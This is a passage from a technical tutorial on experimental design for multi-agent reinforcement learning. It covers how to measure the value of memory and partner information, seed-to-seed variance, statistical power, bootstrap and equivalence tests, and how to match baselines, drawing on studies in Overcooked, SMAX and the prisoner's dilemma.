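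Few experiments have plotted such a curve for memory of a partner. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) come close in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Their Overcooked agent has a separate policy for each of several groups of similar partners, and chooses among them by inferring what the current partner intends to do. They varied the window for this choice from 1 to 400 steps. Larger windows generally gave higher returns, but small ones suited partners that changed their behaviour, because old evidence about such a partner can be misleading. The window limited only the evidence used to identify the partner, so it did not affect the agent's ability to cook.

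A flat curve is harder to interpret. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tested transformers that adapt to a partner without further training, by reading a record of 500 to 10,000 steps of past play. On one difficult layout, the AD method scored −7.9 with 500 steps, −7.6 with 1,000 and −8.8 with 2,000. Another method, DPT, improved from −15.9 to −8.7 over the same range, and even longer records helped only modestly. The paper concludes that the transformers did not use long histories effectively in the hardest settings, so the older steps may still have contained plenty of useful information about the partner.

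Ni and colleagues give a reason why training might produce such agents. To adapt to its partner, an agent must learn several strategies and remember enough to choose among them, and neither skill helps without the other. A single compromise strategy is easier to learn, and training can get stuck on it. They demonstrate this in a guessing game where each partner has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4. The ego agent sees the coded message, guesses the number and then learns the answer, so over 16 rounds it could work out the code. As the number of training partners grew, a single agent trained with all of them fell behind the method that identified the partner explicitly. A memory curve for the single agent would have made the game seem to require less memory than it does.

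### Crossing sight with memory

Limiting an agent's memory usually removes knowledge of the environment as well as knowledge of the partner. For example, the memoryless cooking agent of Mon-Williams and colleagues could not keep count of its own onions. An experimenter can separate the two effects by training four agents: one with both memory and sight of the partner, one with only memory, one with only sight of the partner, and one with neither.

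Suppose we add a door task to the matching game. A light at the start shows which of two doors hides a reward of 2, and the agent chooses a door after the tenth round. An agent without memory has to guess, so it earns 1 on average from the doors. Sighted agents see the partner's latest pick in each observation. The best returns are as follows.

| | With memory | Without memory | Gain from memory |
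|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner | 10.38 | 8.88 | 1.50 |
| Blind to the partner | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

The sighted agent gains 1.50 from memory. The blind agent gains 1.00, all of it from remembering the door, because it has no partner picks to remember. The difference of 0.50 is what the sighted agent gains by remembering the partner's earlier picks. Comparing only the sighted agents with and without memory would have overstated this gain threefold.

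This subtraction is exact here because the door and the matching game don't affect each other. In a kitchen, remembering the pots and remembering the partner might interact. A blind agent with memory may infer the partner's speed from the pots, and the subtraction then understates the value of remembering the partner. It can also overstate that value, because remembering which pot is nearly ready may be worth more to an agent that can see its partner coming with a plate, and the subtraction counts that extra value as part of the value of remembering the partner.

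The prediction game of Tessera and colleagues has this four-way design. Its agents observe only their neighbours' previous actions, so blinding an agent removes only its information about its partners. In the trials with two fixed partners, agents needed both observations and memory to predict well, but they needed to remember very little about their partners. For example, a partner might repeat each action three times before moving on to the next. By the formula in the paper's appendix, its starting action varies between episodes, but its changes always fall on the same steps. A memoryless agent that sees the last action can do no better than predict a repeat, which is right two times out of three. If it also had a clock, it could predict every action after the first. The recurrent agents could therefore have succeeded just by counting steps and looking at the last action.

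Agents trained together in this game needed neither sight nor memory, so their good scores were little evidence that they could work out hidden information. Tessera and colleagues looked for the same problem in three established benchmarks. In two-player Hanabi, feed-forward agents scored almost the same as recurrent ones. In MaBrax, where several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body, feed-forward agents did better, probably because current joint angles and speeds are enough to choose the next movement. Agents with no observations still earned a fair return in some of these robot tasks. Recurrent agents had a large advantage only in the StarCraft-like battles of SMAX.

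### Memory in 37 scenarios

A year later, Tessera and colleagues extended this comparison to 37 scenarios in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained recurrent and feed-forward agents with 10 seeds per scenario, tuned the training settings for each scenario, and gave every agent its own network. They used two standard algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, but only IPPO in the original Overcooked layouts.

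They paired each recurrent run with the feed-forward run that had the same seed and algorithm, and subtracted the feed-forward return from the recurrent one. They then ranked these differences by size, ignoring their sign, and used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p < 0.05) to check whether the positive differences held more of the high ranks than chance would explain. Memory improved returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest median difference in each group, in the reward units of that game.

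| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory improved return | Median differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple movement and signalling games) | 3 | 3 | 2.50 to 14.84 |
| SMAX | 12 | 12 | 0.17 to 1.24 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | −1,028 to 452 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Overcooked, original layouts | 5 | 0 | −220 to 0 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | −61 to 31 |

The negative values must come from training, because a recurrent agent can ignore its memory and do whatever a feed-forward agent does. In the Overcooked layout with the difference of −220, the recurrent agents fell far short of their best possible return. Memory may therefore still help in some of the 21 scenarios where the test found no improvement. Tessera and colleagues say that their diagnostics describe what common algorithms learn, and that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results.

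They also measured whether the agents' actions depended on the past. Their measure, history–action relevance, is

HAR = I(H; A | O) / H(A | O)

where O is the current observation, A the action and H the agent's history. (In the denominator, H( ) stands for entropy.) The denominator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the current observation, and HAR is the share of this uncertainty that the history removes. A score of 0 means that history adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means that it removes all the remaining uncertainty. By their criterion, which compared each score with the average for shuffled actions, all 37 scenarios showed dependence on history.

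An agent's actions can depend on its history even when memory doesn't improve its return. Suppose two routes to the pot are equally long and a cook always takes the one it took last time. Its history predicts its actions, so HAR is positive, but a cook that chose at random would deliver just as many soups. Results from the three MPE games also suggest that HAR and the benefit from memory don't rise together. HAR was highest in a game where agents spread out to cover different landmarks, and memory added 2.50 to the return there. In a game where a speaker directs a listener to a goal that only the speaker can see, HAR was lower but memory added 14.84. The games score rewards differently, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

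The result of 37 out of 37 is weaker evidence of memory use than it appears. A feed-forward agent chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its true HAR is zero. Yet in the original Coordination Ring layout, the estimate was 0.17 for feed-forward agents and 0.09 for recurrent ones. In one MaBrax task with a four-legged robot, it was 0.46 for feed-forward IPPO agents and 0.02 for recurrent ones. The estimates represented history as a window of past observations for feed-forward agents and as the network's internal state for recurrent ones. The most likely explanation is that the estimator could hold a large observation only approximately fixed, so past observations gave it information about the current one. The shuffled comparison doesn't correct for this, because shuffling the actions breaks their link with the current observation as well as with the past. This problem doesn't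 affect the finding about returns.

Even an accurate HAR would not be specific to partners, because it also rises when an agent depends on other parts of its history, such as onions it has added, enemies that have moved out of view and its own earlier moves. Using separate measures for teammates, Tessera and colleagues found that a teammate's history and current observation helped predict an agent's action in 26 scenarios, beyond what the agent's own history and observation could predict. When they used only the past, a teammate's history helped in 30 scenarios. But the teammates had trained together, so these results don't show how much memory an agent would need with a population of unfamiliar partners.

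### Whether memory can close the gap

When a recurrent agent does no better than a feed-forward one, an experimenter can test whether training is at fault by giving a memoryless agent the information it would otherwise have to remember. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) built the POBAX benchmark on this idea in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. They call an environment memory improvable if agents that see more of the state get more reward than agents that see less, with other factors roughly equal. The benchmark then tests whether an agent with the poorer view can use memory to close the gap.

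They illustrate this with Battleship, where a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. The most limited view shows only whether the last shot hit. A "perfect memory" view marks every previous hit and miss, and a full view also reveals the ships. The first view sets a floor for performance, and the other two set different ceilings, because an agent that remembers everything can match the perfect-memory view but usually not the full one. For partner modelling, the perfect-memory ceiling corresponds to V_full, and a full view that includes the partner's type corresponds to V_type. If an experimenter uses only the full view as the ceiling, the gap between floor and ceiling includes the inference gap, which more memory cannot close.

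Tao and colleagues ran each condition with 30 seeds. In every environment of their final benchmark, agents with more information outscored memoryless agents with less, and three memory-based methods scored in between. This result took careful selection and tuning. In several robot tasks with part of the state hidden, recurrent agents with the restricted view outscored memoryless agents that saw everything. The recurrent agents had less information, so the type of network must have mattered. In another environment, a game about testing rocks, Tao and colleagues trained even the perfect-memory agent with a recurrent network because it learned better that way.

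POBAX deliberately leaves out uncertainty about other agents' policies, so its results don't show how much memory partner modelling requires, but its method would be easy to adapt to that question. In the Overcooked layouts, an experimenter could give a feed-forward agent a running summary of the partner's past behaviour, such as the average time between its actions. If this raised the agent's return, remembering the partner's behaviour would be useful in that layout, and the recurrent agents' failure to benefit from memory would be due to their training.

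### Identity and memory in the prisoner's dilemma

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested agents with different combinations of memory and knowledge of who their partner was. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always earns more by defecting than by cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player received 0.2 if both cooperated and −0.2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0.3 and the other −0.3.

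Son and colleagues had each of 32 learning agents choose an opponent from the other 31 in every round. The agents then used feed-forward networks to decide whether to cooperate, given the opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 actions. In half of the conditions, the networks also received the opponent's identity as a binary number. Each of the six conditions ran for 200,000 rounds with 20 seeds, and the researchers measured the share of mutual cooperation in the last 100 rounds.

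Without identities, the length of the history made no significant difference. With identities, mutual cooperation fell below 0.3 when agents had only one past action, but was above 0.5 when they had 5 or 10, and then no longer clearly differed from the conditions without identities. Son and colleagues suggest that identities initially favour defectors, because a defector can pick one victim and learn only how to treat it, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each agent that exploits it. With longer histories, agents rely less on identity and more on how an opponent has behaved.

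Limiting how many past actions an agent sees does not fully limit its memory. The agents keep learning, so their network weights also store information from earlier rounds, and an opponent's identity number lets an agent apply what it learned about that opponent. An agent that sees its opponent's identity number and one past action may therefore have more information about the opponent than an agent that sees ten past actions and no identity number.

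These results also can't be converted into gaps in return, because the outcome measured is the rate of cooperation. With these payoffs, the average reward per game is 0.2 times the share of mutual cooperation minus the share of mutual defection, so the same cooperation rate can go with different average rewards. The population's average reward also wouldn't show how much the identity numbers help a single agent, because every agent in a condition received the same kind of information and its opponents changed their behaviour as a result. To measure that, an experimenter would have to freeze the other 31 agents and train the remaining one with and without the identity numbers.

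## Chance differences between training runs

The gaps in the matching game came from exact calculation. In a kitchen task, an experimenter has to estimate them from trained agents, and a second set of training runs would give different estimates. Chance differences between runs can hide a small gap or produce one where none exists.

### Why identical training gives different agents

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to one animal. Agents trained with the same algorithm differ because they start with different random network weights and then learn from different experience. Small early differences can grow, since an agent's actions determine what it experiences next. For example, a cook that happens to meet several slow partners early in training may learn to serve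 the soup itself, and then rarely see how fast later partners serve. Even two runs with the same seed can differ, because graphics processors don't always repeat a calculation exactly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this in its list of sources of variation.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, with two standard algorithms. About 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Many of the others were lopsided or had two peaks. In a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs with one algorithm failed. An experimenter who trained five agents this way would have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no failures.

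Differences like these can make one group of runs seem to come from a better algorithm than another group, even when both used the same algorithm. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents that differed only in their seed and averaged their results in two groups of five. A statistical test comparing the groups gave p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no underlying difference between the groups. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split with a large difference doesn't show how often such differences occur.

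Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often chance alone produces a significant difference between groups of training runs. They first compared two groups of runs of the same program, with five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). Next they took 42 runs of a single algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups from them. With five runs per group, one test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them slightly more often, and another gave them about 10% of the time.

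### Training runs, partners and episodes

A gap between two trained agents carries the chance variation of both. If their scores are independent, the variances add:

Var(gap) = σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

Here σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score across seeds, and n is the number of training runs. When both agents have the same σ and n, the standard error of the gap between their average scores is 1.4 times that of either average.

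An average score also depends on which partners the experimenter chose for the test and on chance events within each episode. If n trained agents each play k episodes with each of the same m partners, the variance of their average score is roughly

σ²_seed/n + σ²_partner/m + σ²_episode/(nmk)

This leaves out any chance effect specific to one pairing of agent and partner. Playing more episodes shrinks only the last term, so it may help little. For example, suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 1.0 and the variance between episodes is 0.9, as it is for an agent that matches its partner with probability 0.9 in each of ten rounds. Ignoring the partner term, the standard errors are as follows.

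| Training runs | Episodes per trained agent | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.23 |

A million episodes can measure one trained agent almost perfectly, but they don't show how the next training run will turn out. In *RE-0* (2026), a study of agents that control robots by writing code, training raised a model's success on one task from 34 of 50 episodes to 50 of 50, and the trained model then succeeded in 49 of 50 fresh episodes. But when the researchers repeated the training with two new seeds and the same data, each of the resulting models succeeded in only 33 of 50. On another task, the success count rose from 4 to between 31 and 44 with all three seeds, so a few runs were enough to establish that improvement.

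*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports similar variation between training runs for agents that operate software. An earlier draft relied on a single training run, in which the agent made a particular click in 0 of 14 trials. Across five runs of the same training, agents made that click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76.

When the population has only a few types, the experimenter can remove the error caused by drawing partners at random by testing every agent with each type and weighting the results by the types' probabilities. In the matching game where 90% of partners are type L, an agent that always picks left earns 9.00 with type L and 1.00 with type R. Over 20 episodes with randomly drawn partners, variation in partner type alone gives its average a standard error of 0.54.

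Weighting is impossible when the test partners are a sample from a larger population, such as all the cooks a training method might produce. Testing both agents with the same partners removes differences between partners that affect both agents equally, but the gap between the agents' scores may still vary from partner to partner. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2.0 across partners and there are ten partners, the standard error of the average gap is at least 0.63 (2.0/√10), however many agents the experimenter trains.

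Some experimenters report only their best runs, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did when they kept the best of five for each kitchen layout. This makes the result depend on the number of runs, which is a problem even though the gaps are defined by the best possible policies. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Two identical agents would therefore differ by 0.38 standard deviations on average if one had ten runs and the other had five.

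### How many seeds a gap requires

Suppose that in some larger task the average returns of trained agents equal the best returns in the matching game: 5.00 for the partner-blind agent, 8.38 for the full-history agent and 9.00 for the type-informed agent. Suppose also that each agent's return has a standard deviation of 1.0 across seeds. (The matching game itself is too simple for this, because a blind agent earns 5.00 there whatever it learns.)

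With five seeds per agent, the standard error of any gap is

√(1.0²/5 + 1.0²/5) = 0.632

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. With so few runs, its half-width is the standard error multiplied by a value from Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the standard deviation. For two groups of five, with 8 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.306. The standard error is 0.632, so the half-width is 2.306 × 0.632 = 1.46.

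If an experiment estimated the achievable gap at exactly 3.38, the interval would run from 1.92 to 4.84, clearly above zero. For an estimated inference gap of 0.62, it would run from −0.84 to 2.08, which includes zero. The true inference gap is only 0.98 standard errors above zero (0.62/0.632), and a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean 16% of the time. About one such experiment in six would therefore find that agents do worse when told the partner's type.

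The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of seeds per agent is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the gap, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal values for the 5% level and 80% power. For the inference gap, this gives 2 × 7.85 × 1.0²/0.62² = 40.8, or 41 seeds per agent. (An exact calculation with the t-distribution gives 42.)

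| Seeds per agent | Half-width of the 95% interval | Chance that the estimated inference gap is negative | Power to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.46 | 16% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 8% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 2.5% | 48% |
| 41 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 79% |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to success rates that vary by about 5 percentage points between runs. An improvement of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method to detect, one of 3 points takes 44, and one of 2 points takes 99.

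Few experiments use that many seeds. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how researchers evaluate cooperative agents and proposed a common procedure. Tessera and colleagues cite it for their schedule, which tested agents over 32 episodes after every 5% of training, and used ten seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) also used ten seeds, with 128 test episodes, in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe robot control. In the example, ten seeds would be plenty to detect the achievable gap but would miss the inference gap about three times in four.

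The formula also needs a standard deviation, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of it. Tomilin and colleagues found narrower intervals with 3 seeds than with 20 in two of their tasks, because the first runs happened to agree. Colas and colleagues calculated that an estimate from five runs could easily be 0.6 when the true value is 1.0. An experimenter who relied on the 0.6 would plan for 15 seeds instead of 41, so Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot study.

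The errors in the three gaps are also linked. If the full-history agents train unusually well by chance, the achievable gap will be too large and the inference gap too small by the same amount. One lucky set of runs can therefore make the partner's type look both valuable and easy to discover.

### Bootstrap intervals and interquartile means

Unlike an interval based on the t-distribution, a bootstrap interval does not assume that scores are roughly normal. From each type of agent's n scores, one per training run, the experimenter draws n at random with replacement, computes the gap between the two averages, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. The draws must be of training runs, because pooling the episodes from five runs and resampling those would treat each episode as if it came from a separately trained agent.

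With few runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. If both sets of five runs have a standard deviation of 1.0, the bootstrap interval's half-width is about 1.11, compared with 1.46 from the t-distribution. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two agents to have different variances. Patterson and colleagues use the bootstrap by default but show that it can fail with ten runs. In their example, about 5% of runs fail badly, so ten runs include no failure about 60% of the time, and both the average and its interval are then too optimistic. Welch's test is safer for a partner-modelling experiment with five or ten seeds, though it cannot account for failures absent from the sample.

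*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) popularised another summary, the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, extended an experiment from three seeds to nine, dropped the two best and two worst runs, and averaged the middle five. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues combined the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately for each task.

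Discarding extreme scores can change the conclusion. In *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration methods, one method ranked second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median, because its performance collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. Patterson and colleagues object to discarding such failures because they are part of an algorithm's behaviour, and argue that the interquartile mean is most useful across collections of tasks.

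Discarding failed runs is sometimes right when the aim is to measure a task. Suppose every type-informed agent earns 9.00, eight of ten full-history agents earn 8.38, and the other two earn 5.00 because they never learn to use the partner's picks. The ordinary mean gives an inference gap of 1.30, while the interquartile mean drops both failures and gives the correct gap of 0.62. But if only two of the ten agents learn to use the picks, the interquartile mean drops those two and gives an achievable gap of zero. This second case could plausibly happen, since Ni and colleagues describe training that gets stuck on a compromise strategy. A plot of every run's score would show either pattern.

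### Pairing runs by seed

An experimenter can use the same list of seeds for both agents and average the differences between runs with the same seed. If both agents have standard deviation σ and their scores have correlation ρ across seeds, the variance of the estimated gap is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With a correlation of 0.5, detecting the inference gap takes about 21 pairs instead of 41. A correlation of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

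Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learn, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, without it. Sharma suggests that each seed led the simulation to the same broad tax policy with or without the basic income.

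Blind and sighted cooks may not be so similar, because they receive different inputs from the first step and their training may soon have little in common. Pairing also has a small drawback, because five differences leave only 4 degrees of freedom. If the correlation is zero, the half-width with five pairs is 1.76 instead of 1.46. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.31, so the correlation is worth estimating in a pilot study.

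Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment. If they share one seed, a larger network draws more random numbers when it is initialised, which changes every later draw, including the partners. Separate seeds let the experimenter give both agents the same sequence of partners even when their networks differ in size. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), a recent example of paired analysis, used the same 50 seeds for every variant and computed bootstrap intervals by resampling the seeds.

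### Testing many gaps

Suppose knowing the partner's type doesn't help in any of five kitchens, and an experimenter tests the inference gap in each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each gap is tested at the 1% level. Detecting a gap of 0.62 with 80% power then takes about 61 seeds per agent instead of 41.

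A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It suits a survey of many tasks in which a few mistakes are tolerable. Tessera and colleagues ran 37 tests of whether memory helped and got 16 positive results. If memory never helped, about two tests would be positive by chance, so most of the 16 are probably real, but any one of them could be an error.

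### When a test finds no gap

A non-significant gap is only weak evidence that partner information doesn't help. With five seeds, the test in the example fails to detect the inference gap 86% of the time. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm with five seeds each and found no significant difference by Welch's test (p = 0.1), although the averages were 3,523 and 4,905. With ten seeds each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

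Small experiments also overestimate the gaps they detect. With five seeds, an estimate generally has to exceed about 1.46 to be significant, so if the true inference gap is 0.62, a significant estimate will usually be more than twice that size.

To show that a gap is negligible, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before training, the experimenter chooses a margin below which a gap would not matter. In a kitchen task, this might be half a soup per episode. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin in either direction, rather than zero. The experimenter rejects it only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

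Suppose the margin is 0.50 and the standard deviation is again 1.0. With five seeds per agent, the 90% interval extends 1.18 either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero would fail. If the true gap is zero, the number of seeds per agent for 80% power is

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² × 1.0²/0.50² = 68.5

or 69. Showing that information is worth less than half a point therefore takes more training than detecting a gap of 0.62. With enough seeds, a gap can be both significant and negligible. An interval from 0.02 to 0.10 would exclude zero but lie well inside the margin.

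An equivalence test compares the agents as trained. If neither agent learned to use information about its partner, they may pass as equivalent even though the information is valuable. More seeds can't correct this or make up for badly chosen training settings. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), scores varied more with training settings than with seeds in 92% of the comparisons.

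### The fraction of the gap closed

It is tempting to summarise all three agents in one number, the share of the total gap that the full-history agent closes:

f = (full-history − blind)/(type-informed − blind)

This ratio is 3.38/4.00, or about 84%, in the original matching game and 0.30/1.00, or 30%, in the version where partners pick their own side with probability 0.6. But chance errors can make the denominator very small or even negative.

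With five seeds, each agent's average has a standard error of 0.45. The table shows the effect of slightly smaller errors. In both columns of estimates, the blind agent's score is 0.40 too high and the type-informed agent's is 0.40 too low.

| Partners | True fraction | Estimate if full-history scores 0.40 too high | Estimate if full-history scores 0.40 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own side 0.9 (total gap 4.00) | 84% | 106% | 81% |
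| Own side 0.6 (total gap 1.00) | 30% | 150% | −250% |

A method due to the statistician Fieller gives an honest interval for such a ratio. For each candidate value of f, the experimenter computes

full-history − f × type-informed − (1 − f) × blind

which would be zero on average if that candidate were correct. The interval contains every candidate for which the result is not significantly different from zero. With five seeds per agent and estimates that happen to equal the true averages, the interval in the original game runs from 55% to 124%. In the version with less consistent partners, the method cannot rule out any value of f at all.

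The two gaps with their intervals are therefore more informative than the fraction, unless the total gap is many standard errors above zero. Averaging fractions over several kitchens is even riskier, because one kitchen with a tiny total gap can dominate the average. If the kitchens score reward in the same units, the experimenter can instead divide the sum of the achievable gaps by the sum of the total gaps.

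## Differences between baselines other than information

Training with more random seeds makes the estimated gap between agents more precise, but it doesn't correct for differences other than the information they receive. If the type-informed agents train for twice as long as the blind ones, a hundred seeds of each will give a precise estimate of the combined effect of the partner-type label and the extra training.

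### What has to match

| What must match | Example of a mismatch | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Only the type-informed agent has a layer for processing the label | Give every agent the layer |
| Input size | Deleting the partner from the observation shrinks the blind agent's network | Keep the inputs and fill them with a constant |
| Training steps | One agent trains for 30 million steps, another for 100 million | Use the same number, and check that returns have levelled off |
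| Tuning effort | One agent uses settings chosen for another | Try the same number of settings for each |
| Reward shaping | Only one agent earns a bonus for putting onions in the pot | Use the same bonuses in training and leave them out of the measured return |
| Partner population | Stronger agents get harder partners | Draw the same partners with the same fixed probabilities |

Researchers comparing methods often break several of these rules at once. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the official versions of two rival methods and trained them for 100 million and 3 billion steps. They trained the other methods, including their own, for 30 million, and tuned their own separately for each environment. Their method still coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than the two rivals trained for longer, which is a useful result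 about the method. But if a blind and a type-informed baseline had differed this much in training and tuning, nobody could tell how much of the difference in their performance came from information.

Networks tuned with equal effort can end up with different settings. In the MaBrax robot tasks, Tessera and colleagues tried 32 learning rates for recurrent networks and 32 for feed-forward ones. The learning rate determines how far each update moves a network's weights. For a four-legged robot, the rate they chose for the recurrent network was ten times the feed-forward network's. For another robot, it was about a fifth of the feed-forward network's. A single shared rate could have favoured a different network in each task.

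*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for network size. Its agent, PIP, plays a kitchen game in which each cook sees only a 7 × 7 window around itself. PIP predicts where its unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. It has 591,000 weights, while GAMMA, a rival method, has 463,000. When Yang and colleagues enlarged GAMMA to about PIP's size, its score fell from 163.3 to 145.8. PIP scored 249.0, so its advantage didn't come from size alone.

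Training partners can greatly affect an agent's score. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Kang and colleagues trained agents partly with copies of themselves and partly with partners that had learned to avoid certain states. These agents scored 168.0 with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained only with their own copies scored 38.3. Some training methods also change the mix of partners as the agent learns. Of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, MEP favours partners with which the agent does badly, and GOAT trains an adversary to find such partners. A blind and a sighted agent trained with either method would face different partners, even if both started with the same list of partners.

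Reward shaping adds small rewards for intermediate steps, because an agent rewarded only for finished dishes may learn very slowly. A bonus for every onion put in the pot also gives the agent a reason to handle onions whatever its partner is good at, so the bonus can hide the value of knowing the partner. Yang and colleagues reduced their bonuses towards zero during training, which limits this effect.

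### When information makes learning easier

A type-informed agent can score higher than a blind one even when the best actions don't depend on the type. Suppose a cook's best routine is the same with every partner, but the pair delivers 20 soups if the partner is fast and 8 if it is slow. The total gap is zero. During training, the critic predicts the return, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than predicted. If the two types are equally common, a critic that isn't given the type predicts 14 soups at the start of an episode. Whatever the cook does then looks 6 soups better than predicted with a fast partner and 6 soups worse with a slow one.

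If other chance events give the number of soups a standard deviation of 2, the prediction errors have a variance of 4 when the critic receives the type as input and 40 when it doesn't. The blind agent then needs about ten times as many episodes to evaluate its actions equally well. After the same number of steps, it may still perform worse than the type-informed agent, and the experimenter would report a positive gap. A shuffled label would not reveal this problem, because it doesn't reduce the noise.

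An experimenter can remove this advantage by giving the partner's type to every agent's critic, including the blind agent's. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that a critic can receive any extra signal about the hidden state without biasing the policy updates. They also found that a few well-chosen signals can work as well as the full state, or better. The type-informed agent would still have its other advantage, which is that it never has to learn to recognise partners.

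Checking whether the type-informed agent uses its label also helps. In their study of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues counted memory as beneficial only if recurrent agents earned more and their actions depended on their history. All 16 scenarios that met the first condition also met the second, but a similar check can be applied to labels. If the experimenter changes the label during a test and the agent acts exactly as before, its higher return must come from something other than acting on the type.

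### When a label makes learning harder

The opposite error occurs when the type-informed agent gets too little practice with each type. If a kitchen has 36 equally common partner types and the label has one input for each, with only the current partner's input switched on, the weights attached to each input are trained on about 830,000 of 30 million steps. The blind agent can use all 30 million to learn one routine. If the label instead gives the partner's two speeds as numbers, the type-informed agent can apply what it learns with one partner to others with similar speeds.

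Undertraining affects play with rare types most. In the matching game where 90% of partners are type L, suppose the type-informed agent has learned to pick left with type L but still picks at random with type R. It earns 0.9 × 9.00 + 0.1 × 5.00 = 8.60, less than the 8.78 of the best full-history agent. The inference gap then appears to be −0.18 instead of 0.22. The true gap can't be negative, so an experimenter can tell there is an error. If the agent instead earned 7.00 with type R, the gap would appear to be 0.02, which an experimenter could easily believe.

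*Contextualize Me* (2022) tested agents in environments whose properties varied, and gave some agents the true properties as a plain extra input. This improved performance in some cases but not all. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an agent has learned to use a label just because the label is correct.

An agent can also learn the wrong response from a label that groups different partners together. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) calls this problem type confounding. Suppose the label "fast" covers both careful and clumsy cooks, and routine B delivers one more soup than routine A with either kind of cook.

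| | Careful partner | Clumsy partner | Average during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine A | 9 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Routine B | 10 | 4 | 4.6 |

The last column shows the averages for an agent that happened to try A with careful partners 90% of the time and B with clumsy partners 90% of the time. This agent would prefer A, the worse routine. Drawing partners at random, regardless of what the agent is doing, prevents this in the long run.

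All these shortfalls affect any reference that is itself a trained agent. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, compares an agent's return with that of an approximate best response to each partner. If the approximation is poor, the tested agent seems closer to the ideal than it is.

### Positions the agent never practised

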